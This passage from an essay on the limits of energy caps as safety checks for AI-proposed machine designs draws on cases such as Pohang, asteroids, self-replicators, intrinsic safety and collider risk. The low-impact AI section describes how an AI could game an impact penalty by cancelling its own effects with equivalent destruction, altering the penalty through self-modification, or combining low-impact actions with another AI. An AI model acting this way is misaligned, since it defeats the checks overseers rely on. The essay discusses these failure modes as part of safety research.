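G is the stiffness of the rock, V is the volume of water injected minus the volume that flows back out, and M₀ is the total seismic moment. The moment of each earthquake is G times the area that slips times the distance it slips. At Pohang, about 6,000 cubic metres of water stayed in the ground. With a stiffness of 30 billion pascals, the limit is 3.6 × 10¹⁴ newton-metres, equivalent to a single earthquake of magnitude 3.6. An earthquake of magnitude 5.4 has a moment about 440 times this limit.

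McGarr and Majer (2023), in *The 2017 Pohang, South Korea, Mw 5.4 main shock*, reply that this doesn't refute the limit, which was meant only for *induced* earthquakes, those that stay within the rock that the water has weakened. A *triggered* earthquake starts in that rock but continues along the fault beyond it, releasing strain that had built up naturally. The smaller earthquakes near the wells had stayed within the limit until early November 2017.

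This defends the formula but makes it much less useful as a safety limit, because nobody knows in advance whether an earthquake will stop at the edge of the weakened rock. According to *Seismic moment evolution during hydraulic stimulations* (Bentz, Kwiatek and colleagues, 2020), earthquakes at an injection site may grow stably or become "unbound", in which case only the size of the faults and the connections between them limit the magnitude. The change can happen at any time during the injection, or not at all.

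At Pohang the fault was much larger than the region that the water had affected. Shapiro, Kim and Ree (2021), in *Magnitude and nucleation time of the 2017 Pohang Earthquake*, report that the aftershocks stretched over about 11 kilometres, while the small earthquakes during pumping had filled a region of about one kilometre. They conclude that the local faults very likely determine how large a triggered earthquake becomes, and that the injection affects how probable it is. Their formula for the chance of an earthquake of at least magnitude M is

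W = 1 − exp(−V × 10^(Σ − bM)).

Here Σ describes how readily the site produces earthquakes per cubic metre of water, and b describes how quickly their number falls as magnitude rises. If a planned volume V gives a 10% chance of a damaging earthquake, half the volume gives about a 5% chance, but the earthquake would be just as large if it happened. A cap on the water or on the pumps' energy therefore reduces the risk but no longer guarantees a limit on the energy released.

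Shapiro and colleagues also found that time predicts the largest magnitude better than volume does. Across many sites, the largest magnitude rises by about 1 for every tenfold increase in the time since pumping began. The largest earthquake took about a hundred times longer to occur at Pohang than at Basel, so the rule predicts a magnitude of 5.4 at Pohang, 2 more than Basel's 3.4. The close match with Pohang's actual magnitude is partly luck, because individual sites vary considerably around the average. Operators also don't know beforehand when the largest earthquake will come, so Shapiro and colleagues recommend recalculating W from the small earthquakes while the pumps are running.

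The energy stored in the surroundings can be as hard to determine as the response to a trigger. *Stochastic poromechanical analysis forecasts a notable exceedance probability* (Wu, Vilarrasa and colleagues, 2026) compared six published estimates of the stresses in the rock at Pohang. Estimates of the strongest horizontal stress ranged from 168 to 256 million pascals. Using the friction measured in a laboratory, three of the six implied that the fault should have slipped before anyone pumped any water, and the other three implied that it was far from slipping.

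Wu and colleagues therefore ran many calculations with stresses, friction and fault angles drawn from the plausible range. They estimated a 7% to 15% chance of an earthquake at least as large as the real one. In their two basic versions of the fault, the pumping had raised the water pressure there by only 0.06 or 0.7 million pascals, compared with an atmospheric pressure of 0.1 million. They conclude that even small disturbances can set off damaging earthquakes on a fault already close to slipping. Their forecast benefited from hindsight, including data on a fault whose danger had become obvious only afterwards.

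### Steering energy that is already moving

A device can also do harm by redirecting energy that would have been released anyway. Water that falls 50 metres at a rate of 100 cubic metres a second delivers 49 million watts. Turning the handle of a small control valve may take 100 joules of work, and it can determine whether that water goes through a turbine or into a village.

Railway points work in the same way. A 1,000-tonne train travelling at 20 metres per second has 200 MJ of kinetic energy. A small motor can move the rails that send it left or right with a few thousand joules. The train has the same energy on either track, but on one of them it may hit a stationary train.

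If R counts only the extra energy a device releases, it is zero for railway points. A more useful figure is the ratio of the energy in the steered flow to the energy needed to steer it. For the train and a 2,000-joule motor, this ratio is 100,000. It still doesn't measure the danger, because it is the same whether the other track is empty or occupied.

A small push can also redirect the far larger energy of an asteroid. A rocky asteroid 100 metres across, moving at 20 kilometres per second relative to the Earth, has about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to about 60 million tonnes of TNT. If a spacecraft changes the asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres per second, after ten years the asteroid will be about 6,300 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been, which is roughly the radius of the Earth. This estimate ignores the sun's gravity, which can enlarge the effect. A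 rocket could provide the push with about 4 × 10¹⁰ joules, less than a millionth of the asteroid's kinetic energy.

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that any technology able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Large impacts are so rare that Sagan and Ostro thought misuse of the technology might endanger people more than the asteroids it was meant to stop. Causing an impact is harder than preventing one, however. A push in almost any direction may make an asteroid miss, while an attacker needs a suitable asteroid and has to guide it to a small target over years, during which other people could notice and intervene.

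An energy cap can't distinguish a spacecraft built to protect the Earth from one built to attack it. Both could have the same engine, fuel and mass, and differ only in the direction of the push. That direction depends on who controls the spacecraft, which can't be determined from a parts list.

### Machines that copy themselves

A small device could also gather energy and material over time by building copies of itself from what it finds around it. If it weighs one milligram and every machine makes one copy in each round, the mass after n rounds is 2ⁿ milligrams. After 50 rounds it is

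2⁵⁰ × 1 mg ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ mg,

or about 1.1 million tonnes. Each copy still weighs one milligram and would pass a cap on the mass of a single machine. By the bound from its chemical elements, the original can release at most 358 joules.

Physical law limits the speed of this growth but doesn't prevent it. In a 2000 analysis, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas assumed that such machines would need about 100 MJ to turn each kilogram of living matter into copies. At that rate, the million tonnes would take 1.1 × 10¹⁷ joules, nearly all of it from outside the first machine. If each round took a day, the last one would need about 650 billion watts, nearly a fifth of the world's average electricity use. To get that power from sunlight, the machines would have to cover more than 3,000 square kilometres.

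The energy ends up as heat, which makes fast growth easier to notice. Freitas calculated that machines consuming all life on Earth would need about 20 months if they warmed the planet by no more than about 4 °C, and that faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. This is some reassurance about fast growth, provided that somebody is watching and can respond. It doesn't apply to the first few dozen rounds of replication, when the machines are too few to cause noticeable warming, since they weigh only about one tonne in all after 30 rounds.

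A better protection is to make the machines depend on something they can't get from their surroundings. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, recommended safeguards for molecular manufacturing in its guidelines, including absolute dependence on a single artificial fuel or on artificial "vitamins" that don't occur in any natural environment.

A checker can treat this as a limit on materials. If every copy needs at least m grams of an ingredient that the machines can neither make nor find, and people supply M grams in total, then

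number of machines ≤ M/m.

Suppose each one-milligram machine needs a microgram of the ingredient and people supply one gram. Then there can never be more than a million machines, with a total mass of one kilogram, however much sunlight and other material surrounds them. Growth stops after about 20 rounds.

The arithmetic is easy, but its assumptions need evidence. A chemical element is a safer limiting ingredient than a rare compound, because a machine that can rearrange atoms may become able to make the compound, while no chemical reaction can create an element. Machines might still collect traces of the element from soil or seawater. The checker also needs proof that every copy needs the ingredient. If a copying error produced a machine that could do without it, the limit would no longer apply to that machine's descendants. For the same reason, the Foresight Institute discouraged designs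 that could evolve.

In 2015, groups led by George Church at Harvard and Farren Isaacs at Yale tested this kind of dependence in living cells by altering the bacterium *E. coli* so that it needed a synthetic amino acid. Church's group grew about a hundred billion cells and found none that survived without it. A single cell reaches that number in 37 doublings. Fifty doublings produce about ten thousand times as many, so a cell that survives without the amino acid could still appear in a larger population. A proof covering every possible copying error would be stronger evidence than any cell count, but nobody has one for a living cell.

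### Harm that needs almost no energy

Some designs are dangerous without tapping any large store of energy. A microgram of protein releases about 0.02 joules when it burns, yet less than a microgram of the most poisonous proteins can kill a person by blocking a process the body depends on. A limit on materials could forbid these proteins by name, but that again requires listing every harm.

A virus particle contains almost no energy, but it uses the energy and materials of the cells it infects to make more particles. A cap on the total mass of a sample would have to be unreasonably low to exclude a virus.

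Messages can do harm through the people who receive them. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency sent a correction 38 minutes later. The radio signal delivered far less than a millionth of a joule to each phone, about as much as a routine weather alert would have, so any difference in effect came from what people understood the message to mean.

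Large amounts of energy can also be harmless. Warming an Olympic swimming pool of 2,500 cubic metres by 10 °C over several days takes about 105 GJ, the energy released by 25 tonnes of TNT. An energy cap low enough to exclude a serious bomb would exclude the pool heater too.

A device can thus be safe without meeting an energy cap, as the pool heater is, and meeting the cap doesn't make the poison safe. The cap only guarantees that the device itself can't supply more than the stated energy to an explosion, a collision or a fire, which is useful where those are the main dangers.

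### Counting every consequence

One reply to all these examples is to extend the limit to everything the device causes. The checker would then add the earthquake's energy to that of the pumps, and the million tonnes of copies to the mass of the first machine. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the 100 kWh limit objected that every action would exceed such a limit, because every action eventually influences larger flows of energy. Even a footstep disturbs the air, and after some weeks the disturbance may determine where a storm forms.

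In their 2012 paper on confining an oracle, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom contrast a stray electron with an aimed stream of electrons. Every computer lets an occasional electron escape, so a rule against any effect on the outside world would forbid running the computer. A stream aimed at outside equipment could have a large effect. Both carry a trivial amount of energy and both change the world, so neither measuring energy nor banning all effects distinguishes them.

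To count the effects that matter, one has to say what the world would have been like otherwise. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a world in which nobody succeeded in turning the AI on. They imagine that the signal that starts it passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X mean that the signal gets through and ¬X that it doesn't. The AI then tries to maximise

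U = u − μR,

where u measures success at its task, R (here a penalty, not the release ratio) measures how far the world given X differs from the world given ¬X, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The task score u has an upper limit, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous success.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing each of the two worlds by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, and comparing the probabilities of the results. Comparing the worlds atom by atom would be useless, because they differ everywhere. Using probabilities also keeps many accidental effects from counting as high impact. In their example, an AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter's changed mood decides a close election. If nobody could have predicted this, the breakfast hardly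 changes the probability of either election outcome, so the AI's impact counts as low.

A simple model shows how small uncertainties about other events can almost completely hide the effect of an action. Suppose that a hurricane forms exactly when an odd number of 1,001 small events occur, and that the AI controls one event and can predict each of the others with 99% confidence. Changing its own event always changes whether the hurricane forms, but shifts the probability that the AI can calculate for the hurricane by only 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion.

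This doesn't help when the large effect is predictable. In an online debate about an earlier version of the proposal, one participant imagined an oracle whose "yes" to a mathematical question completes a proof, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. An oracle that foresaw this would expect a large impact from answering, and perhaps from refusing to answer. A critic warned that the oracle might then act forcefully to cancel its own effects. If its answer prevented a hurricane, for example, it would have a reason to cause equivalent destruction, so that the world looked as it would have without the AI.

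The formula for R also matters more than it may seem. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, as one possibility, the largest difference in probability for any single combination of measurements:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|,

where V is a complete list of results. Suppose that 30 of the measurements are as random as coin tosses, and one more records whether a certain city exists. Each combination of tosses has a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI destroys the city, every combination with the city falls from one in a billion to zero, and every one without it rises from zero to one in a billion. R is then only a billionth, although the city is gone.

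Adding up all the differences and halving the sum corrects this, and gives the city's destruction the maximum score of 1. But the score is very sensitive to small changes. If turning the AI on moved each of a billion independent coin-like measurements from 50% to 50.01%, the score would be above 0.99. The penalty for a trivial influence on everything would be almost the same as the penalty for destroying a city. Someone has to decide which measurements matter and how much, which requires some of the judgments about harm that the method was meant to avoid.

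Another of their measures is how much evidence a later observer would need to tell whether the AI had been on. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace, for example, probably had little impact. But where strong earthquakes are common, an earthquake that the AI set off might be poor evidence that it had been running, so the measure could rate the AI's impact as low despite the damage to people's houses.

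### Wanted effects and combined effects

A useful AI has to change something, so any penalty on impact needs exceptions. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that gradually lowering μ until the AI starts to act may be unsafe, because there may be no safe setting between doing nothing and doing something dangerous, or the safe range may be so narrow that one step passes over it.

They also consider exempting the AI's message from the penalty. The AI could then write whatever helps with its task but would have a reason to avoid affecting the world in other ways. They note that the message can still be very dangerous. For an AI that designs machines, the message is the design, so the exemption covers what a cap is supposed to control. The two methods could work together if the penalty discourages the AI from acting outside its job and the checker limits what the design contains.

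In another of their examples, a laser must deflect an approaching asteroid. One AI calculates the horizontal aim and another the vertical aim. Each considers only what would happen if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss, so each can give the correct number and still count its own impact as low. With both numbers, the laser hits the asteroid and saves the Earth. People would have to arrange this deliberately, and it fails if each AI can detect that the other is running.

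Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a series of AIs, each with a low impact, might have a large impact together. Similarly, an AI could propose one machine that contains a fuel and another that can ignite it. A checker that applies the caps to each machine alone, in otherwise empty surroundings, would pass both.

In their proposal, the AI calculates R from its own beliefs about the world, so a mistake in how the programmers define those beliefs could let the AI change the penalty by changing itself. A cap on designs need not have this weakness. Having a separate checker calculate R would require predicting the stock market in Shanghai with and without the pipe robot, which a checker that only adds up masses and heat values could not do.

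The baseline can be hard to establish even after the event, as at Pohang. McGarr and Majer argue that the Pohang earthquake could have happened without the project, noting that a natural earthquake of magnitude 5.4 had struck Gyeongju, about 40 kilometres away on the same fault system, 14 months earlier. Most other researchers blame the injections, and Wu and colleagues describe this view as commonly accepted. The depth of the slip does not clearly indicate the cause. It was between 2 and 6 kilometres at Pohang and around 15 at Gyeongju, but McGarr and Majer attribute the difference to the warmer rock typical of geothermal sites.

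The energy attributed to the project also depends on when the count ends. If the injections set off an earthquake that would otherwise have come in 2060, the project accounts for the whole release of more than 100,000 GJ in a count that ends in December 2017. It accounts for almost none in a count that ends in 2100, because the same energy would have been released by then without the injections.

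## Setting the limit below what the surroundings can be triggered by

The best answer to the trigger objection is to limit the inputs a device can give its surroundings, as well as its total energy. The *threshold* of an energy store is the smallest input that sets it off. If a device can never deliver an input that large, it can't release the energy stored around it.

Engineers have used this method for about a century in places where gas may leak. In October 1913 an explosion at Senghenydd colliery in Wales killed 439 miners and a rescuer. Investigators thought a spark from the electric signalling equipment was the most likely cause. The coil in a signal bell stores energy in its magnetic field and releases it as a spark when the circuit opens. The bells ran on low-voltage batteries, which many people had considered harmless. Researchers then worked out how to design circuits whose sparks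 can't ignite the gas, even when something breaks. Engineers call this *intrinsic safety*.

The current rules are in the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Explosive atmospheres* (2023), the seventh edition of IEC 60079-11. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres* (2024) adopts the same text for India.

### From a gas to a limit

The designer first states which gas may surround the equipment. The standard sorts gases into groups and uses one test gas to represent each: methane for mines (Group I), propane for Group IIA, ethylene for IIB and hydrogen for IIC.

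The *minimum ignition energy* of a gas is the energy of the weakest spark that can ignite its most easily ignited mixture with air. Published values are about 0.28 millijoules (mJ, thousandths of a joule) for methane and 0.02 for hydrogen. A capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, holds

E = ½CU²,

where C is its capacitance and U the voltage. For a capacitor of 1 microfarad (µF) at 24 volts, this is ½ × 0.000001 × 24² = 0.000288 joules, or 0.288 mJ. The same capacitor is thus just above the threshold for methane and about 14 times above the one for hydrogen.

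Laboratories obtain these minimum values with a carefully chosen gap between the electrodes. In ordinary circuits, sparks usually occur where metal contacts touch and separate, and the metal absorbs part of the energy. The standard therefore uses a test machine that imitates bad contacts. Four tungsten wires, each 0.2 millimetres thick, slide over a slotted cadmium disc in a chamber full of explosive gas. The circuit under test is connected to the wires and the disc, so their movement repeatedly opens and closes it. A battery-powered circuit must not ignite the gas during 400 turns of the wires, which take about five minutes.

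Before each series of tests, engineers check that the machine is sensitive enough. They connect a 95-millihenry coil, which must ignite the gas within 440 revolutions of the machine at a set current. A coil of inductance L carrying a current I stores energy ½LI². The set current is 110 milliamperes (mA) for methane, which gives 0.57 mJ, and 30 mA for hydrogen, which gives 0.043 mJ.

Engineers don't have to test every circuit, because the standard also has tables based on many earlier tests. These are its limits for capacitors at 24 volts, including a safety factor:

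| Group | Test gas | Largest capacitance allowed | Energy stored | Result for 1 µF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Methane | 5.25 µF | 1.5 mJ | Passes |
| IIA | Propane | 3.35 µF | 0.96 mJ | Passes |
| IIB | Ethylene | 0.93 µF | 0.27 mJ | Just fails |
| IIC | Hydrogen | 0.125 µF | 0.036 mJ | Fails by a factor of 8 |

Even with the safety factor, the limit for methane is about five times the published minimum ignition energy, because a low-voltage spark between touching contacts ignites gas inefficiently. The limit falls as the voltage rises. For hydrogen without a safety factor, the table allows 20 µF at 10 volts, which stores 1 mJ, but only 0.05 µF at 50 volts, which stores 0.06 mJ.

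So even for a single gas, the threshold in joules varies with the kind of circuit. A checker could apply the lowest threshold to all circuits, but it would then reject many safe ones. Using a different limit for each kind of circuit requires information about how the energy will arrive as well as how much there is.

### The safety factor

For most assessments, the standard requires engineers to multiply a capacitor's voltage, or a coil's current, by 1.5. Stored energy grows with the square of either, so this multiplies the energy by 2.25. The 1 µF capacitor at 24 volts has to pass as if it were charged to 36 volts, at which it would hold 0.65 mJ.

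If raising the voltage or current is impractical, engineers can test the device in a gas that ignites more easily than the one it is meant for. For equipment meant for methane, they can fill the chamber with 52% hydrogen and 48% air, which the coil needs only about 73 mA to ignite.

The safety factor matters because the test is short. Four hundred turns produce about 1,600 sparks. If none ignites the gas, the chance of ignition could still be as high as 0.19% per spark, at 95% confidence. For power supplies that limit their output with transistors, the standard offers a procedure that targets an ignition probability below 1.16 in a million. Showing this directly would take about 2.6 million sparks without an ignition, or more than five days of continuous running.

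Instead, engineers test such a supply and a simple circuit of the same voltage and current in at least three gas mixtures that are easier to ignite than the real one, and count the ignitions in each. The supply passes if it causes no more ignitions than the simple circuit in the mixture that is hardest to ignite, and if its ignitions decrease at least as quickly as the simple circuit's as the mixtures become harder to ignite. It also passes if any of the tests produces no ignition. This extrapolation assumes that the trend continues down to the real gas.

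According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, its tables are based on a probability of ignition rather than a sharp limit. A circuit that complies with them may still ignite the gas in the test machine, partly because the machine's sensitivity varies.

### Which faults to assume

A circuit that is safe when it works may become dangerous when a part fails. The standard has three levels of protection:

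| Level | Counted faults | Safety factor on voltage or current |
|---|---|---|
| ia | Up to two | 1.5 with no fault or one, 1.0 with two |
| ib | Up to one | 1.5 |
| ic | None | 1.0 |

At levels ia and ib, a part's fault counts towards the total only if the part meets the standard's requirements, which usually include running it at no more than two-thirds of its rated voltage, current or power. The engineer must assume that any other part fails in the most dangerous way, and that all such parts can fail together. For a microchip, this means any combination of short circuits and breaks between its pins.

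The standard doesn't let designers dismiss a fault in a chip by arguing that it is rare. This rule would suit a checker of AI-proposed designs, because the AI could otherwise leave out an inconvenient fault by supplying a low failure rate.

Engineers need not consider every fault, however. A suitable resistor may fail by breaking the circuit, but they can disregard a short circuit through it and so rely on it to limit the current. In one of the standard's examples, a 23.5-volt battery feeds a circuit through a 300-ohm resistor. A short circuit beyond the resistor draws 78 mA, or 118 mA with the safety factor, which is below the 275 mA limit for hydrogen. The result is the same however much energy the battery stores, even if it stores 3.6 MJ like the pipe robot's, 13 billion times the energy needed to ignite methane, as long as the resistor always stands between the battery and the gas.

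### Connecting devices

A sensor in a gas area often gets its power through a cable from a supply in a safe area. Both may be safe on their own and dangerous together, so manufacturers publish a set of limits for each, known as *entity parameters*. Control Design's *How intrinsic safety aims to protect low-energy systems or signals from sensors* (2024) explains how to match them. In the following inequalities, o marks the limits of the supply's output and i those of the sensor's input:

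U_o ≤ U_i
I_o ≤ I_i
P_o ≤ P_i
C_i + C_cable ≤ C_o
L_i + L_cable ≤ L_o

The first three lines ensure that the supply can't deliver more voltage, current or power than the sensor can safely take. The last two limit stored energy. C_i and L_i are the capacitance and inductance that the sensor presents to the circuit, while C_o and L_o are the most that anyone may connect to the supply, including the cable, which also stores energy.

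Suppose a supply for use with hydrogen delivers at most 24 volts, 80 mA and 0.48 watts, and the sensor accepts up to 28 volts, 100 mA and 0.7 watts. The supply is within the sensor's limits for voltage, current and power. At 24 volts, C_o, the most capacitance that may be connected to the supply, is 125 nanofarads (nF). If the sensor has 10 nF and the cable has 0.2 nF per metre, the cable can be at most 575 metres long. With the same devices and 600 metres of cable, the total is 130 nF and the circuit fails the check.

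Coils and capacitors can also reinforce each other. If the connected devices have more than 1% of both the allowed capacitance and the allowed inductance, a simple rule in the standard halves both allowances. Adding a small coil to the sensor could therefore reduce the longest allowed cable from 575 metres to about 260.

This scheme is attractive because checking it only takes comparing five pairs of numbers and doesn't require knowing what the sensor is for. It also partly addresses the problem of AI-designed machines that are harmless alone but dangerous together. But it covers only declared connections and the kinds of energy on the list.

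### Why the method works for gas

A certificate for hydrogen applies to hydrogen in ordinary air near atmospheric pressure. Extra oxygen makes the gas easier to ignite. In a mixture of 60% hydrogen and 40% oxygen, the test coil can ignite the gas at about 20 mA instead of 30 mA, which lowers the stored energy needed from 0.043 to 0.019 mJ. With 30% oxygen at about twice atmospheric pressure, 15 mA (0.011 mJ) is enough. A robot certified for hydrogen in air could therefore be unsafe in a pressurised pipe that oxygen has entered.

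They can also measure the threshold. The test chamber only needs to hold a quarter of a litre, so they can explode the gas as often as they like. Nobody could test the fault at Pohang repeatedly like this. By some estimates it should have slipped before any pumping, so its threshold may already have been zero, in which case no positive cap would have been low enough. The energy limits for robots that touch people are more like those for gas, because researchers could measure the pressure at which contact begins to hurt.

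Lastly, the standard specifies in advance which faults the circuit must withstand. Both this list and the list of ways to ignite the gas can be incomplete. For the 2023 edition, IEC excluded the protection of certain gas sensors for hydrogen, because their catalyst can ignite the gas without electrical input. It also added a requirement to consider sparks from single lithium cells, after some caused ignition when short-circuited in tests. The standard is still being corrected, and the British edition, BSI's *Explosive atmospheres* (2024), includes a second corrigendum from 2026.

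The standard also limits surface temperatures, since a hot component can ignite gas without a spark. But it applies only to electrical equipment, so it doesn't cover the robot's tapping hammer, which delivers up to 2.5 joules per blow. Steel striking rusty metal can throw off sparks, so the checker would need a separate threshold for mechanical impacts.

The method also excludes many useful machines. According to Control Design, only low-energy equipment, mainly sensors, actuators and their signals, can use intrinsic safety. In one common arrangement for connecting instruments, the power supply may deliver no more than 5.32 watts at levels ia and ib. The robot's drive motors would probably need more. Its designer could put them in a casing strong enough to contain an explosion, but safety would then depend on the casing instead of on sparks too weak to cause an explosion.

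### Thresholds that nobody can measure

Testing a trigger is too dangerous when a single release of energy would be a catastrophe. Evidence from natural triggers may be a substitute. If the same energy store has already been exposed to a stronger natural trigger many times without releasing its energy, a weaker trigger should be safe.

The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument in 1983 to assess particle colliders. Some theories allow that empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. A violent enough collision might then trigger a change to a lower state, which would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Hut and Rees pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have long been colliding at higher energies than any accelerator could reach in the foreseeable future.

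To compare the two, one has to work out how much energy is available in each collision. A collider can make two beams meet head-on, so that nearly all of their energy is available. When a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The available energy is roughly

E_available = √(2 × E × mc²),

where E is the energy of the cosmic ray and mc² is the mass-energy of a proton, 938 million eV. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was designed for 14 trillion eV per collision. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ eV to match this. Detectors have recorded cosmic rays above 10²⁰ eV, and a proton with that energy makes about 430 trillion eV available, roughly 30 times as much as the LHC.

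In 2008 a CERN safety review estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's planned collisions about 100,000 times. From the absence of a disaster alone, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of one in the next repetition is below about 3 in 100,000. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, a risk at that limit amounts to 240,000 expected deaths. The Earth's survival is also biased evidence, because nobody would be here to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed.

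The argument is much stronger when it includes the sun and billions of other stars. Cosmic rays hit them too, they are far larger targets, and astronomers can see that stars don't keep vanishing. This evidence can't rule out a change in empty space itself, which would reach us almost as soon as its light, leaving almost no time to observe it. For that case, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 from the Earth's age. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction became likely. The Earth formed rather late, so they concluded that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years on average.

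### When the natural trigger is different

In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano found a gap in the simple cosmic-ray argument when they examined microscopic black holes, which some speculative theories allowed the LHC to make. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate at once, but Giddings and Mangano asked what would happen if the black holes did not.

A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light, and if it had no electric charge, it would pass straight through the Earth. At a collider, where two beams meet head-on, some black holes could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. A collider could therefore have an effect that cosmic rays could not, even though its collisions have less energy, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that this danger is absent.

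Giddings and Mangano chose white dwarfs and neutron stars because they are dense enough that they would stop even the fast black holes. A white dwarf has about as much mass as the sun in a body the size of the Earth. If trapped black holes could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth within the sun's lifetime, those made by cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs or neutron stars that astronomers know to be very old. This repaired the argument but made it depend on a longer chain of calculations about how black holes slow down and grow.

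Such a chain may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the LHC as their main example. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

A safety argument normally estimates only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of error then adds a one in a million chance of disaster, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the argument's estimate. Calculating P(X | A) more precisely would make almost no difference to that total.

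Ord and colleagues didn't conclude that the LHC was dangerous. Their formula can't produce a risk estimate by itself, because P(X | ¬A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails, has to be guessed. For the collider it may be tiny, since most physicists would doubt the disaster even without the cosmic-ray argument. Still, the formula shows why several independent arguments are worth more than one very precise one.

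Nuclear weapons provide examples of a correct and a mistaken calculation. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller considered whether a bomb could start a fusion reaction that spread through the atmosphere. They concluded that this was unlikely because hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, and no later test has ignited the atmosphere. But the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, which the United States tested in March 1954, expected it to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and it released the energy of 15 million. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. The bomb would have released 2.5 times the energy allowed by a cap based on their calculation.

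### Triggers that someone designs

Natural precedent is less reliable for machines than for particle collisions. Only a few properties of a collision between two protons matter, such as the energy and speed of what it produces, yet physicists at first overlooked the speed. A machine with a hundred thousand parts can differ from every natural event in far more ways.

A machine can aim its energy. Sunlight can fall on dry grass all summer without setting it alight, but a lens 5 centimetres wide, with a focal length of 10 centimetres, focuses about 2 watts of this light into a spot less than a millimetre across. The light there is nearly 3,000 times as intense, which is enough to start a fire. A machine can also direct energy by using an object of the right shape. A key that needs less than a joule to turn can open a locked door that may have withstood fifty years of storms.

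Energy can also build up before it is released. A one-microwatt source, which supplies far less power than the light falling on a fingernail, can charge the 1 µF capacitor to 24 volts in under five minutes. The capacitor can then discharge in a tiny fraction of a second and ignite hydrogen. Intrinsic safety therefore limits capacitance and inductance as well as power. What already happens in nature provides no such limit unless natural processes in the same place also store energy and release it suddenly.

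Timing has a similar effect. Pushing a swing repeatedly in step with its motion can make it go much higher than a single push would. Without friction, n equal pushes in step give the swing n times the speed of one push, and therefore n² times the energy. Pushes at random moments partly cancel, so they give only n times the energy on average. After 100 pushes, the swing pushed in step has 100 times as much energy as one pushed at random would have on average. Natural shocks mostly come at random, but a machine can measure the response and time its pushes to match.

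A natural event is therefore a valid precedent only if it was at least as strong as the device in every respect that matters, including concentration, suddenness and timing. An AI searching for an effective trigger will tend to find the respects in which natural triggers were weak. Even an AI asked only for the loudest echo from a pipe using the least battery power has a reason to propose tapping at the pipe's natural frequency.

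Suppose lorries shake a buried pipe every day with more energy than one of the robot's 2.5-joule taps. This is good evidence that a single tap won't break the pipe, but weak evidence that a hundred taps in step won't. The checker can require a separate circuit, outside the control of the robot's software, to space the taps at random. The lorries are then much better evidence, because they don't arrive in step either. The checker still has to compare the total energy of the taps with what the lorries deliver.
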